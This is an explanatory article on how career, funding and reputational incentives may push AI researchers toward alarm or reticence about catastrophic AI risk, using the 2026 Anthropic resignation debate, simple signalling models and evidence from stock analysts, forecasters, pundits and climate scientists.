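# Career, funding and reputational incentives toward alarm or reticence among AI researchers

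## Who speaks about AI risk, and why their words may differ from their beliefs

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. In September 2026 the public argument turned to whether the people who warn of that risk mean what they say. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing in a post that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed him. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) thought it reckless not to take such people seriously, since dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened to them over the preceding months. Axios' *AI's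 extinction debate breaks containment* reported that other observers saw calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic's planned share listing.

Reading the posts more closely will not do much to show whether their writers are sincere, because a frightened researcher and a salesman could write the same words. A sincere warning can also serve as marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the risk can be real and the warning can still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. Richard Seymour makes the marketing charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. So a listener cannot infer from a company's profit whether the person giving the warning believes it.

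### Beliefs, statements and errors

A public statement is what a person says under their own name to an audience that can reward or punish them, and it may differ from what they privately believe. Alarm, as used here, is a public statement that puts the risk higher than the speaker believes it to be. A frightening statement that the speaker believes is a warning instead. Reticence is silence about the risk, or a public statement that puts it lower than the speaker believes it to be.

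False alarm and false reassurance are errors about the world, regardless of what the speaker believed or intended. A false alarm warns of a harm that does not come, as when a family leaves the house because they smell gas and the smell turns out to be from the drains. False reassurance means denying or staying silent about a harm that does come, as when a mechanic passes brakes that soon fail.

It is easy to confuse whether a warning is sincere with whether it comes true. A roofer may warn of a leak he doesn't expect, and the roof may still leak in January. Honest people also regularly raise false alarms, especially about unlikely dangers. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten separate dangers a 10 percent chance will, on average, see nine of them fail to occur. A list of predicted harms that never happened is therefore weak evidence that anyone misstated a belief.

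In September, those who thought the warnings insincere accused the speakers of overstating their fear, while Coxon accused people, including some of the same speakers, of understating it. VandeHei and Allen quote his claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" while they express fear in private. That is one man's report of conversations with people he did not name, and it deserves the same scrutiny as the opposite charge.

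Much of the dispute is about p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The event and the time span vary from speaker to speaker, so comparing the figures doesn't show who is more worried or more candid. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Hubinger put extinction at more than 10 percent within the next decade and added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to Axios in 2025 of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer about what happens and when. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has given 10 to 20 percent. Axios describes this as a chance of human extinction, whereas *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a chance of AI-driven catastrophe. Paul Christiano,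 who once led alignment work at OpenAI, attaches a condition. If people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

### Four groups of speakers

University researchers depend on hiring and tenure committees, peer reviewers and grant-makers. Tenured professors are hard to dismiss, so they are freer to say unwelcome things, while doctoral students looking for academic posts lack that protection. Both care what their colleagues think of them, which can push them toward alarm or reticence, depending on whether their department regards talk of extinction as foresight or as an embarrassment.

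Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Their staff depend on a single employer for salary, shares, promotion and access to models that outsiders have not seen. Rival labs are often the natural next employers, so people may be cautious about what they say even before a lab hires them. One applicant to Anthropic agreed to describe a job interview to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) only anonymously, for fear of hurting future job opportunities. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise advanced models, wrote in support of Coxon. TheWrap notes that he did so in a personal capacity, which separates his views from the company's, though he still depends on it for his salary.

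Donors, boards and a fairly small professional community in which people know one another hold the power at safety nonprofits. An organisation that exists to reduce a danger has a reason to keep attention on it. It also has reasons for restraint, since it may want legislators to trust its figures and labs to let it test their models.

Scientists in government institutes, such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), answer to political superiors and to the legislatures that set their budgets. They also need the cooperation of the companies whose models they examine. Their superiors may already have taken a position. After Coxon's post, a top Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so that official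 does not command its scientists, but the remark gives federal employees some idea of what the administration wants to hear.

People move between these groups. Christiano went from OpenAI to CAISI, where he was head of safety, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. A speaker may therefore weigh the reactions of past and future employers as well as the present one. The press and the public can also reward speakers in all four groups with attention, and the public is receptive to warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

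### Distortion, selection and sincere disagreement

When a group of experts sounds far more worried about AI than an outsider expected, its members may be misreporting what they think, which is distortion. They may instead be honest but unrepresentative because of who joins the group, who stays in it or whom journalists choose to quote, which is selection. Or the experts and the outsider may sincerely disagree about the evidence, in which case at least one of them is wrong about AI. The same explanations apply to a group that sounds calmer than expected.

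The public record cannot separate the effect of who speaks from the effect of speakers saying something other than what they believe. In an invented example, a field has 100 researchers, and ten of them sit on a conference panel. The moderator asks each panellist whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. Eight say yes, though an outsider in the audience had expected four.

| Explanation | Researchers in the field who privately say yes (of 100) | Panellists who privately say yes (of 10) | Panellists who publicly say yes (of 10) |
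|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 40 | 4 | 8 |
| Selection | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Sincere disagreement | 80 | 8 | 8 |

Under distortion, four panellists say yes against their own view, perhaps because a funder is in the audience. Under selection, everyone is honest, but the organiser invited eight of the forty worried researchers and only two of the sixty others. Under sincere disagreement, the panel is both honest and representative, and the outsider had assumed that most experts would read the evidence as he does. The audience sees only the last column. A secret ballot among the panellists would reveal distortion, because it would produce four yeses instead of eight, but it would not distinguish selection from disagreement. That would require a poll of the whole field. No ballot can show whether the eighty researchers or the outsider judged the evidence correctly.

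The same table applies when panellists sound calm. If two say yes where the outsider expected six, the panellists may fear ridicule, the organiser may have favoured optimists, or the panellists may sincerely be optimistic.

Real cases have the same ambiguity. Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior an AI developer's employee is, the more concerned that employee is. Senior staff may own more shares and so have more reason to talk up the technology (distortion). Worried people may have joined early and risen to senior positions (selection). Or senior staff may know more about where the research is heading and be right to worry. The remark is an insider's impression rather than a measurement, and nothing in it favours one of these explanations over the others.

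Some evidence helps distinguish between these explanations, though less than those who cite it tend to claim. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that the concerns go back decades, although chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product. This timing is a good argument that a financial stake in the companies did not create the belief. It does not rule out selection, and may even support it, because people who already held the fear went on to found the companies. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015.

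Hiring can also select for people who worry about AI risk. All candidates at Anthropic go through a culture interview, and an applicant who spoke to Axios recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A company that hires based on such answers may end up with a more worried staff than the field at large, even if everyone there says what they believe. But applicants also have a strong incentive to give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

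The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a clear example of sincere disagreement in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He takes the Anthropic staff to believe what they wrote, but thinks they are mistaken because, in his view, agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own. He also suspects that a technological salvation ideology drives the work. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted at length in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, says Coxon is "exaggerating" what AI is likely to do soon. "Exaggerating" can mean either saying more than one believes or believing too much. Marcus introduces the remark as a disagreement about timing, so he seems to mean the second, and is therefore not accusing Coxon of alarm as defined above.

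Incentives can also change what people believe, as well as what they say. An employee whose savings are in a lab's shares may come to find the reassuring arguments persuasive without noticing the influence, and the same may happen to a fundraiser for a safety nonprofit with the frightening arguments. Such people report their beliefs accurately, so they would give the same answer in a secret ballot as in public. Introspection is a weak safeguard, since people would find this kind of bias hard to see in themselves.

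### Motive and the weight of testimony

A claim can be true even if the person making it gains from it. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is a mistake that logicians call the genetic fallacy. For example, a fire-extinguisher salesman who says that the kitchen is on fire may be right, even though he has a motive to say so.

A speaker's incentives affect how much a listener should change their mind on hearing a claim. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Say a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dam is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. An engineer with no stake would warn 80 percent of the time if the dam were unsafe and 10 percent of the time if it were sound. The ratio is 8, so a warning should raise the listener's odds to 2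 to 1, or a probability of about 67 percent. An engineer who sells repairs might warn 90 percent of the time if the dam were unsafe and 60 percent of the time if it were sound. That ratio is 1.5, so the same warning should raise the probability only to about 27 percent. If the engineer would warn whether or not the dam was safe, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 20 percent.

The listener's estimate that the dam is unsafe does not drop below 20 percent. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the engineer were more likely to warn about a safe dam than about an unsafe one, and a plain financial interest in warnings gives no reason to think so. By itself, such a motive can at most make testimony worthless as evidence.

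The arithmetic is just as useful for silence. Imagine an engineer whose employer punishes warnings, and who therefore warns 30 percent of the time if the dam is unsafe and 2 percent if it is sound. A warning from this person has a ratio of 15 and takes the listener to about 79 percent. Silence from the same person brings the listener down only to about 15 percent, whereas silence from the engineer with no stake would bring the listener down to about 5. (These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding rates for AI researchers.)

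In its October 2026 share registration, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, who observes that companies about to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers have reason to include such a sentence whether or not the executives are worried, so it is about as likely to appear in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1). It therefore adds little to what a listener knew about the executives' beliefs, and it is no evidence that the risk is small.

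Repetition needs a similar discount. Lichtenberg applies the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade to Coxon's post. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether it is true or false. The post's more than 100 million views therefore do not show whether it is accurate, and people who repeat it are not independent sources for its claims.

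A sincere speaker can still misjudge the risk. Talking Points Memo treats the warnings as coming from people speaking broadly in good faith, but argues that they have no framework for deriving such probabilities. Whether Coxon meant what he said, or stood to gain from it, does not affect that objection.

People on every side can question their opponents' motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston defends those who warn about AI risk, concedes that many well-funded groups are working to spread the message, and argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives are promoting the backlash. A listener who discounts warnings because of the money behind them has to apply the same rule to reassurances. Motives matter most when the listener has only the speaker's word; VandeHei and Allen, for example, describe the September warnings as "impossible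 to validate or appraise". They matter less when a researcher publishes an experiment that a hostile colleague can repeat, because the listener can then examine the result without considering the researcher's motives.

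## How unequal penalties change what a speaker says

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends partly on what the speaker stands to gain or lose by speaking. Economists who study expert advice analyze this with small models, and a very simple one covers most of what matters for AI risk. The numbers below are illustrative.

### The speaker's threshold

Suppose a speaker privately believes that a disaster has probability p, and she must either warn of it or stay silent. If she warns and no disaster comes, she suffers a penalty f for the false alarm, such as ridicule or the loss of an advisory post. If she stays silent and the disaster comes, she suffers a penalty m for having missed it. Whether or not the disaster comes, warning also brings an immediate reward a, such as attention or a grant, and an immediate penalty s, such as her employer's anger.

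By warning she can expect a − s − (1 − p)f, and by staying silent she can expect −pm. Warning is better for her when the first amount exceeds the second, which happens when

p > (f + s − a) / (f + m).

The right-hand side is her threshold. With no immediate consequences (a = s = 0), the threshold is 50 percent if both errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed disaster, it falls to 10 percent. A doctor is in roughly this position if patients sue over missed tumours but only complain about unnecessary scans. If the penalty for a missed disaster is only 0.1, the threshold rises to about 91 percent, and the speaker keeps quiet even when she thinks a disaster is far more likely than not.

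An immediate reward of 0.5 for warning would lower the doctor's threshold from 10 percent to 5, while an immediate cost of 0.5 would instead raise it to 15. She warns whatever she believes if the reward is large enough (a greater than f + s), and never warns if the cost is large enough (s greater than a + m).

Immediate rewards and penalties matter more when the penalties for being wrong are far off. Suppose the same speaker cares only a tenth as much about penalties many years away, so that f shrinks to 0.1 and m to 0.9. With no immediate consequences, her threshold is still 10 percent, because both penalties shrank by the same factor. But an immediate penalty of 0.5 for speaking raises it to 60 percent, and an immediate reward of 0.5 makes her warn regardless of what she believes. Researchers who talk about what AI may do in 20 years are closer to this case than weather forecasters are.

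Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, derive a threshold of the same form for an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. She loses reputation if the risky option fails and gains some if it succeeds. If she would lose 3 from failure and gain 1 from success, she recommends the risky option only when she is at least 75 percent sure it will succeed. A bonus of 2 for success lowers the threshold to 50 percent. Unlike the reward a, this bonus goes only to an adviser who proves right. A speaker on AI risk may hope for similar credit for having foreseen a disaster, which would be added to m in the denominator of her threshold.

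### The threshold society would want

Suppose needless precautions would do society harm F and an unheeded disaster would do it harm M. The public then wants to hear a warning whenever the probability of disaster, p, exceeds F / (F + M). The distortion is the difference between the speaker's threshold and the public's. When M is 99 times F, the public's threshold is 1 percent, so a speaker with a threshold of 10 percent keeps quiet about risks between 1 and 10 percent that the public would want to know about. When M is only 4 times F, the public's threshold is 20 percent, and the same speaker warns too readily.

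So a speaker's incentives alone do not show in which direction she errs. Judging that also requires a view of F and M, which people disagree about. Someone who thinks slowing AI down would delay great medical advances puts F high, and may call a warning excessive when another person finds it overdue, even if both accept the same p.

A speaker can warn too readily without overstating the risk. If she believes the risk is 6 percent and says so on television for the publicity, her statement still matches her belief. Her warning becomes alarm if she says only that AI "could kill us all", knowing that her audience will take this to mean it probably will. Someone who calls the risk "speculative", knowing that people will hear "negligible", understates it in the same way.

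### When nobody is left to assign blame

If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to blame the people who said it wouldn't happen, so m is close to zero and the threshold becomes 1 + (s − a)/f. The threshold is 100 percent when the immediate reward and cost of speaking cancel out. A speaker who cared only about blame would then stay silent even if she thought extinction 99 percent likely, because she could be blamed only for a false alarm. Nobody would be left to credit a correct warning either.

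The penalty for a false alarm may also be close to zero, since a warning that AI might someday kill everyone sets no date by which it can be proved wrong. Researchers are therefore not necessarily understating the risk. If f and m are both negligible, the speaker compares only a with s. She would warn at a probability of 0.1 percent among people who applaud warnings and stay silent at 60 percent among people who mock them, so a listener could learn from her statement about the people around her but nothing about AI.

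Conscience can restore the link between belief and speech. Most people would hate to have kept quiet about something that might kill their children, and they feel this beforehand, whether or not they would survive to regret it. If that feeling weighs as much as a penalty of 9, against a false-alarm penalty of 1, the threshold for speaking up returns to 10 percent. Conscience can also discourage warnings, for instance in a researcher who dreads frightening the public for no reason. The model doesn't specify how strong either feeling is.

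One objection to treating m as zero is that smaller disasters would probably come first, and their survivors would punish whoever had offered reassurance. The model can account for this. Suppose that the penalty for a wrong reassurance is 9 if people are there to impose it, that the penalty for a false alarm is still 1, and that the immediate benefits and drawbacks of speaking cancel out. If there is an even chance that a smaller disaster exposes the reassurer before the final one, the expected penalty is 4.5 and the threshold is 18 percent. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold is 53 percent. If it is one in a hundred, the threshold is 92 percent, close to the 100 percent that applies when there are no smaller disasters.

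The objection is therefore strong if warning shots are likely, but they may not be. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against relying on numerical estimates of extinction risk, but they grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk it may be too late. The objection's strength also depends on what the reassurer said. A long power cut caused by an AI system would embarrass someone who had said that these systems are under control, but it would not disprove the narrower claim that AI will not wipe out humanity. So the objection shows that m is not zero for people who make specific reassurances, but not that m is close to proportional to the harm. It also assumes that people punish experts for reassurance that turns out to be wrong.

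### What a listener should infer

When a speaker's threshold falls, she speaks up on weaker evidence, so she warns more often whether the risk is high or low. When her threshold rises, both rates fall. The table shows how this affects a listener who starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. Its first row uses the warning rates of the dam engineer with no stake.

| Speaker's situation | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after silence |
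|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Audience rewards alarm | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Employer or colleagues punish speech | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Listener cannot tell which of the last two applies | 60% | 23% | 39% | 11% |

(All rates are invented. The last row averages the two above it, for a listener who thinks them equally likely.)

A listener who doesn't realise that people are punished for speaking up will underestimate the risk whether he hears silence or a warning. After silence, he will put the chance at 5 percent when he should put it at 15, and after a warning he will put it at 67 percent when it should be 88.

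The last row probably best describes an ordinary newspaper reader, who has heard both that AI researchers profit from frightening people and that their employers silence them. Hearing a warning should still move his estimate, to about 39 percent. He would learn more from finding out which story is true of the particular speaker than from hearing the warning again from someone else in the same position.

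Revealing a speaker's interests can reduce the reputation she gains by reporting evidence against them. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of named experts, each of whom leans toward one answer, for example because of a funder or an employer, and faces a private penalty for reporting evidence against it. After the experts report, an auditor either names each expert's leaning, publishes only the number who lean each way, or publishes nothing about their leanings. Later everyone learns the right answer and judges how able each expert is. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their leaning, an expert who instead goes with contrary evidence gains four times as much reputation if the auditor publishes nothing as she does if it names each expert's leaning. She gains five times as much as under naming if it publishes only the count.

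People who know an expert's leaning discount what she says, but when she is wrong, they also blame the bias rather than her competence. Discounting a researcher's view because of where he works may be sensible for a listener, but it gives the researcher less reason to depart from the view people expect of him. Publishing only a count would not help much with AI researchers, since most people in the field know who employs whom. Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledge that a count cannot restore anonymity when outsiders can infer leanings from public affiliations.

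### Why experts herd, and when they exaggerate

So far we have taken the penalties f and m as given. In models of career concerns, they come from employers and clients trying to work out which experts are competent.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein show that managers who worry about their reputation may copy one another and ignore their private information. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains the argument in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful private information, or dumb, with only noise, and neither knows which they are. Two smart managers would receive the same information, so if the two managers disagree, at least one must be dumb.

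In one example, half of all managers are smart, and a smart manager's information is right 80 percent of the time. The first manager has declined to invest, and the second has information in favour of investing. If observers assume that the second manager acts on his information, they will afterwards judge the chance that he is smart as follows.

| | He turns out right | He turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
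| He contradicts the first manager | 53% | 13% |
| He copies the first manager | 65% | 46% |

The two pieces of information conflict, so he thinks success and failure equally likely. He can expect a reputation of 33 percent if he follows his own information and about 56 percent if he copies, because being wrong with others damages his reputation much less than being wrong alone. Once observers realise that he would copy whatever his own information was, they can learn nothing about that information from his choice.

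Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required smart managers to have correlated information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, show that it usually doesn't. The first manager's choice also changes what the second expects to happen, and that alone can make him pretend his own information agreed with the first's.

An expert may herd even when no one has spoken before her. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, consider a forecaster who combines public and private information. Suppose the public expectation is that the economy will grow by 2 percent, her own analysis points to 6, and she trusts the two equally. Her honest forecast is 4. If her clients take it as honest, they can work backwards to the 6, and they will judge her by how close 6 comes to the actual figure. But she expects the actual figure to be about 4,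 so she would like them to think her analysis pointed to 4. If she forecasts 3, they will infer 4.

Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that she can still credibly tell them whether her information is above or below the public expectation, but not how far. If this carries over to AI, a researcher who cares about her reputation can convey that she is more worried than her colleagues, but will have trouble conveying how much more.

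Forecasters exaggerate when the prize goes to whoever comes closest. A forecaster who stays near the consensus has to share any win with many others, so she has a reason to move away from it. In the growth example, with many competitors, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a forecast of about 4.5, above the honest forecast of 4. Forecasters who know they are talented have a similar motive even without a contest. Good private information leads to forecasts that differ more from the consensus, so a bold forecast can suggest talent.

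Neither herding nor competition for attention inherently favours alarm or reticence. Herding pulls a researcher toward the views of the people around her, who may put the risk at 1 percent in one department and 30 percent at a safety nonprofit. Competition for attention pushes her away from the consensus in the direction her own information points, so it can produce an overconfident optimist as easily as an overconfident pessimist.

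The evidence from finance, where researchers can check forecasts against results, is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies that found stock analysts give their private information too much weight, and one consistent with herding. They also report that experienced analysts tend to herd less, and that analysts herd more when they forecast further ahead.

Theories differ on how a strong reputation affects what experts say. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, an adviser becomes more cautious as her reputation grows, provided that a visible failure hurts a famous expert more than a success helps her. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a high reputation makes experts less likely to herd, because it gives them confidence in their own information and protects them if things go badly. These models therefore don't establish whether famous AI researchers speak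 more or less freely than obscure ones.

### How far these models apply to AI risk

Ottaviani and Sørensen explicitly assume that everyone later sees the outcome, that the forecast cannot change it, and that the forecaster doesn't care what decisions people make because of her forecast. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who predicts economic growth for a magazine, but all three are doubtful for AI risk.

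Researchers who warn about AI usually want governments or companies to act, and many who play down the risk want them not to. Both groups may slant what they say to influence a decision, even if it hurts their reputation. A warning can also change the outcome. If people heed it and no disaster follows, observers can't easily tell whether the speaker was wrong or the precautions worked, so a speaker whose warning helped may be penalized as if she had raised a false alarm. In the models, all forecasters also start from the same public expectation, whereas AI researchers disagree about what the starting expectation should be.

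Experts may also have to pretend to know more than they do. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) describes a model by Backus and Little in which competent experts avoid admitting ignorance because it makes them look incompetent. On a question as unsettled as this one, "I don't know" may often be the honest answer, but a researcher who fears looking incompetent has a reason to give a confident figure instead, whether high or low.

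The most serious difficulty is that outcomes hardly test the forecasts. The error in a 3 percent growth forecast can be measured, but a p(doom) of 10 percent is consistent with both a catastrophe and the absence of one. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to have the right figure. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, the observer should lower the probability that the first researcher was right from 50 percent to about 48, because she had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second researcher had given it 99 percent. For the odds against her to reach 20 to 1, the two researchers would have to disagree in the same way about roughly 32 separate dangers of this kind, and none of the dangers could come to pass.

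He also can't rely much on her record with easier questions. According to a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, there is no good data on long-range forecasters, and nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat the public expectation. AI risk comes close to that case for a researcher whose standing depends on a single circle of colleagues, because they will judge her long before the outcome is known and can compare her estimate only with their own. If she also seeks journalists' attention, she may instead be pushed toward a more striking estimate, because a journalist can print it without waiting to see whether it was right.

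## What happens to experts who turn out to be wrong

People who warn of disasters often complain that others remember a scientist's false alarms for years but forget false reassurances. If this holds for AI researchers, they will lean toward reticence. The claim that false alarms harm the scientist needs separate evidence from the claim that false reassurances do not. Stock analysts are the easiest experts to check because companies publish their earnings, so anyone can see which analysts were wrong, and databases show where those analysts work the following year.

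### Stock analysts

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast the earnings of listed companies. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At equal accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. Consistent with these risks, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

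The penalty for inaccuracy looks modest in later data. *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (Marcelino, 2015) repeated the analysis for 1983 to 2013, using forecasts by about 18,500 analysts. It counted analysts as having left when their forecasts stopped appearing in a database. In an average year 10.6 percent left, and the least accurate 5 percent were 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than the rest. Experience gave some protection to analysts with poor records, and past performance mattered less after 2003, when regulators had tightened the rules on Wall Street research. The figure is only a rough guide to punishment, because some of those who left moved to investment funds, which may be better jobs.

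These results do not distinguish optimistic errors from pessimistic ones, but Hong and Kubik (2003) did in *Analyzing the Analysts*, a study of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62 percent more likely to move to a less prestigious house, and extremely accurate ones about 52 percent more likely to move to a more prestigious one. Among equally accurate analysts, however, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down. When analysts covered shares that their own house was underwriting (selling to investors on a company's behalf), accuracy protected them less from a move down and optimism protected them more.

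Few analysts move up, so "90 percent more likely" is a small change in absolute terms. In Marcelino's data, about 1.6 percent of analysts a year moved to a larger, higher-status house. If that rate held in the earlier period, optimism would have raised it to about 3 percent.

Hong and Kubik illustrate the pattern with Merrill Lynch. Jonathan Cohen, who would not go along with the figures that company managers gave him, left the firm, and it hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to accept such figures. After the internet shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill gave him Microsoft to cover, a coveted assignment. In 2003, however, the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred him from the securities industry for life, in a settlement in which he neither admitted nor denied its charges. Its case rested on emails in which he had privately disparaged shares his firm recommended to the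 public. An analyst who had sincerely believed in the same shares would probably have kept his licence.

An employer can reward experts for erring in one direction, even when they are no more accurate than their peers. Which direction it rewards depends on its business. A brokerage house earns fees when investors buy, so it benefits from forecasts that are too optimistic. An AI lab also wants investors to buy, but warnings can serve as marketing for it too.

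### Economists and political pundits

Economists who forecast growth or inflation for the press also compete for attention. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that their forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. He used year-end forecasts in Business Week from 1971 to 1992, by 118 economists and 15 econometric models. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), each additional ten years of experience moved a forecaster's growth estimate another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, when growth is often only 2 or 3 percent. The change came mainly from 11 people who had founded firms bearing their own names, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont concluded that bad predictions hurt such founders less than good ones help them.

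Other researchers have had trouble finding the age effect. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, did not find it in the Wall Street Journal's panel from 1982 to 2002, although independent forecasters were again more extreme than those at financial institutions. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, contradicts Lamont with data from the bank's own survey. That survey keeps its forecasters anonymous, whereas Business Week prints their names. A forecaster who cannot get publicity has no reason to give up accuracy for it, so the conflict may be a sign that people forecast differently when they are named. But this is only one comparison, and the two panels may differ in other ways.

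The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* gives the total as 28,000 predictions, while Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* gives 82,361. Each question had three possible answers, so the larger number probably counts every answer separately. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when the experts were 90 percent confident, they were right about 70 percent of the time.

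Begley reports that fame was the best predictor of experts' accuracy, and that the more attention the media gave an expert, the worse the forecasts were. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says the best predictor was style of thinking. Experts who fitted everything to one big idea ("hedgehogs") did worse than those who drew on many small ones ("foxes"). The two accounts are compatible if journalists prefer hedgehogs, and Tetlock thinks they do, because a confident story makes better television. His hedgehogs include people who predicted environmental disaster as well as people who predicted a boom, so the media reward confident forecasts of either kind.

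Experts who had been wrong told Tetlock that they had nearly been right, or that they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. That defence is reasonable where a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm, but the hedgehogs still scored worse after Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for it. Beshears and Milkman found that stock analysts whose unusual forecasts have just proved wrong revise their views less than colleagues near the consensus do, apparently with no financial reason to be stubborn.

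In a review of Tetlock's book quoted by Scientific American, Louis Menand concluded that hardly anyone holds wrong experts to account. Tetlock's scores cannot establish that, because they measure the accuracy of experts' forecasts, not what happens to their careers. His questions were also unusually hard. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions the experts would have thought dumb and would mostly have got right.

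### Climate scientists

Climate science is closer to AI risk than finance is, because its forecasts are long-range warnings that the forecasters often want people to act on. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued that his colleagues were more worried about the ice sheets in private than in public. He thought they feared raising a false alarm more than speaking too late. His evidence came largely from his own experience. He wrote that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group's research, and criticised his work, after he published a 1981 paper on the likely climate effects of fossil fuels. The world has since warmed at least as fast as that paper projected, so he lost the funding for speaking out rather than for being wrong. He kept his post until he retired in 2013.

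*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2013) compared climate projections with outcomes. Sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2001 was below 2 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice had also shrunk faster than models projected. Brysse and colleagues blamed these underestimates on scientific norms of restraint and moderation, which would make scientists cautious even if nobody ever lost a job.

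Temperature does not fit the same pattern. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers (2013), in *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, found that the world had warmed by 0.14°C per decade from 1993 to 2012, while climate models simulated an average of 0.30°C. A run of hot years later narrowed the gap. Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, checked 17 older projections and found 14 consistent with observations, after allowing for wrong assumptions about future emissions and other influences on the climate.

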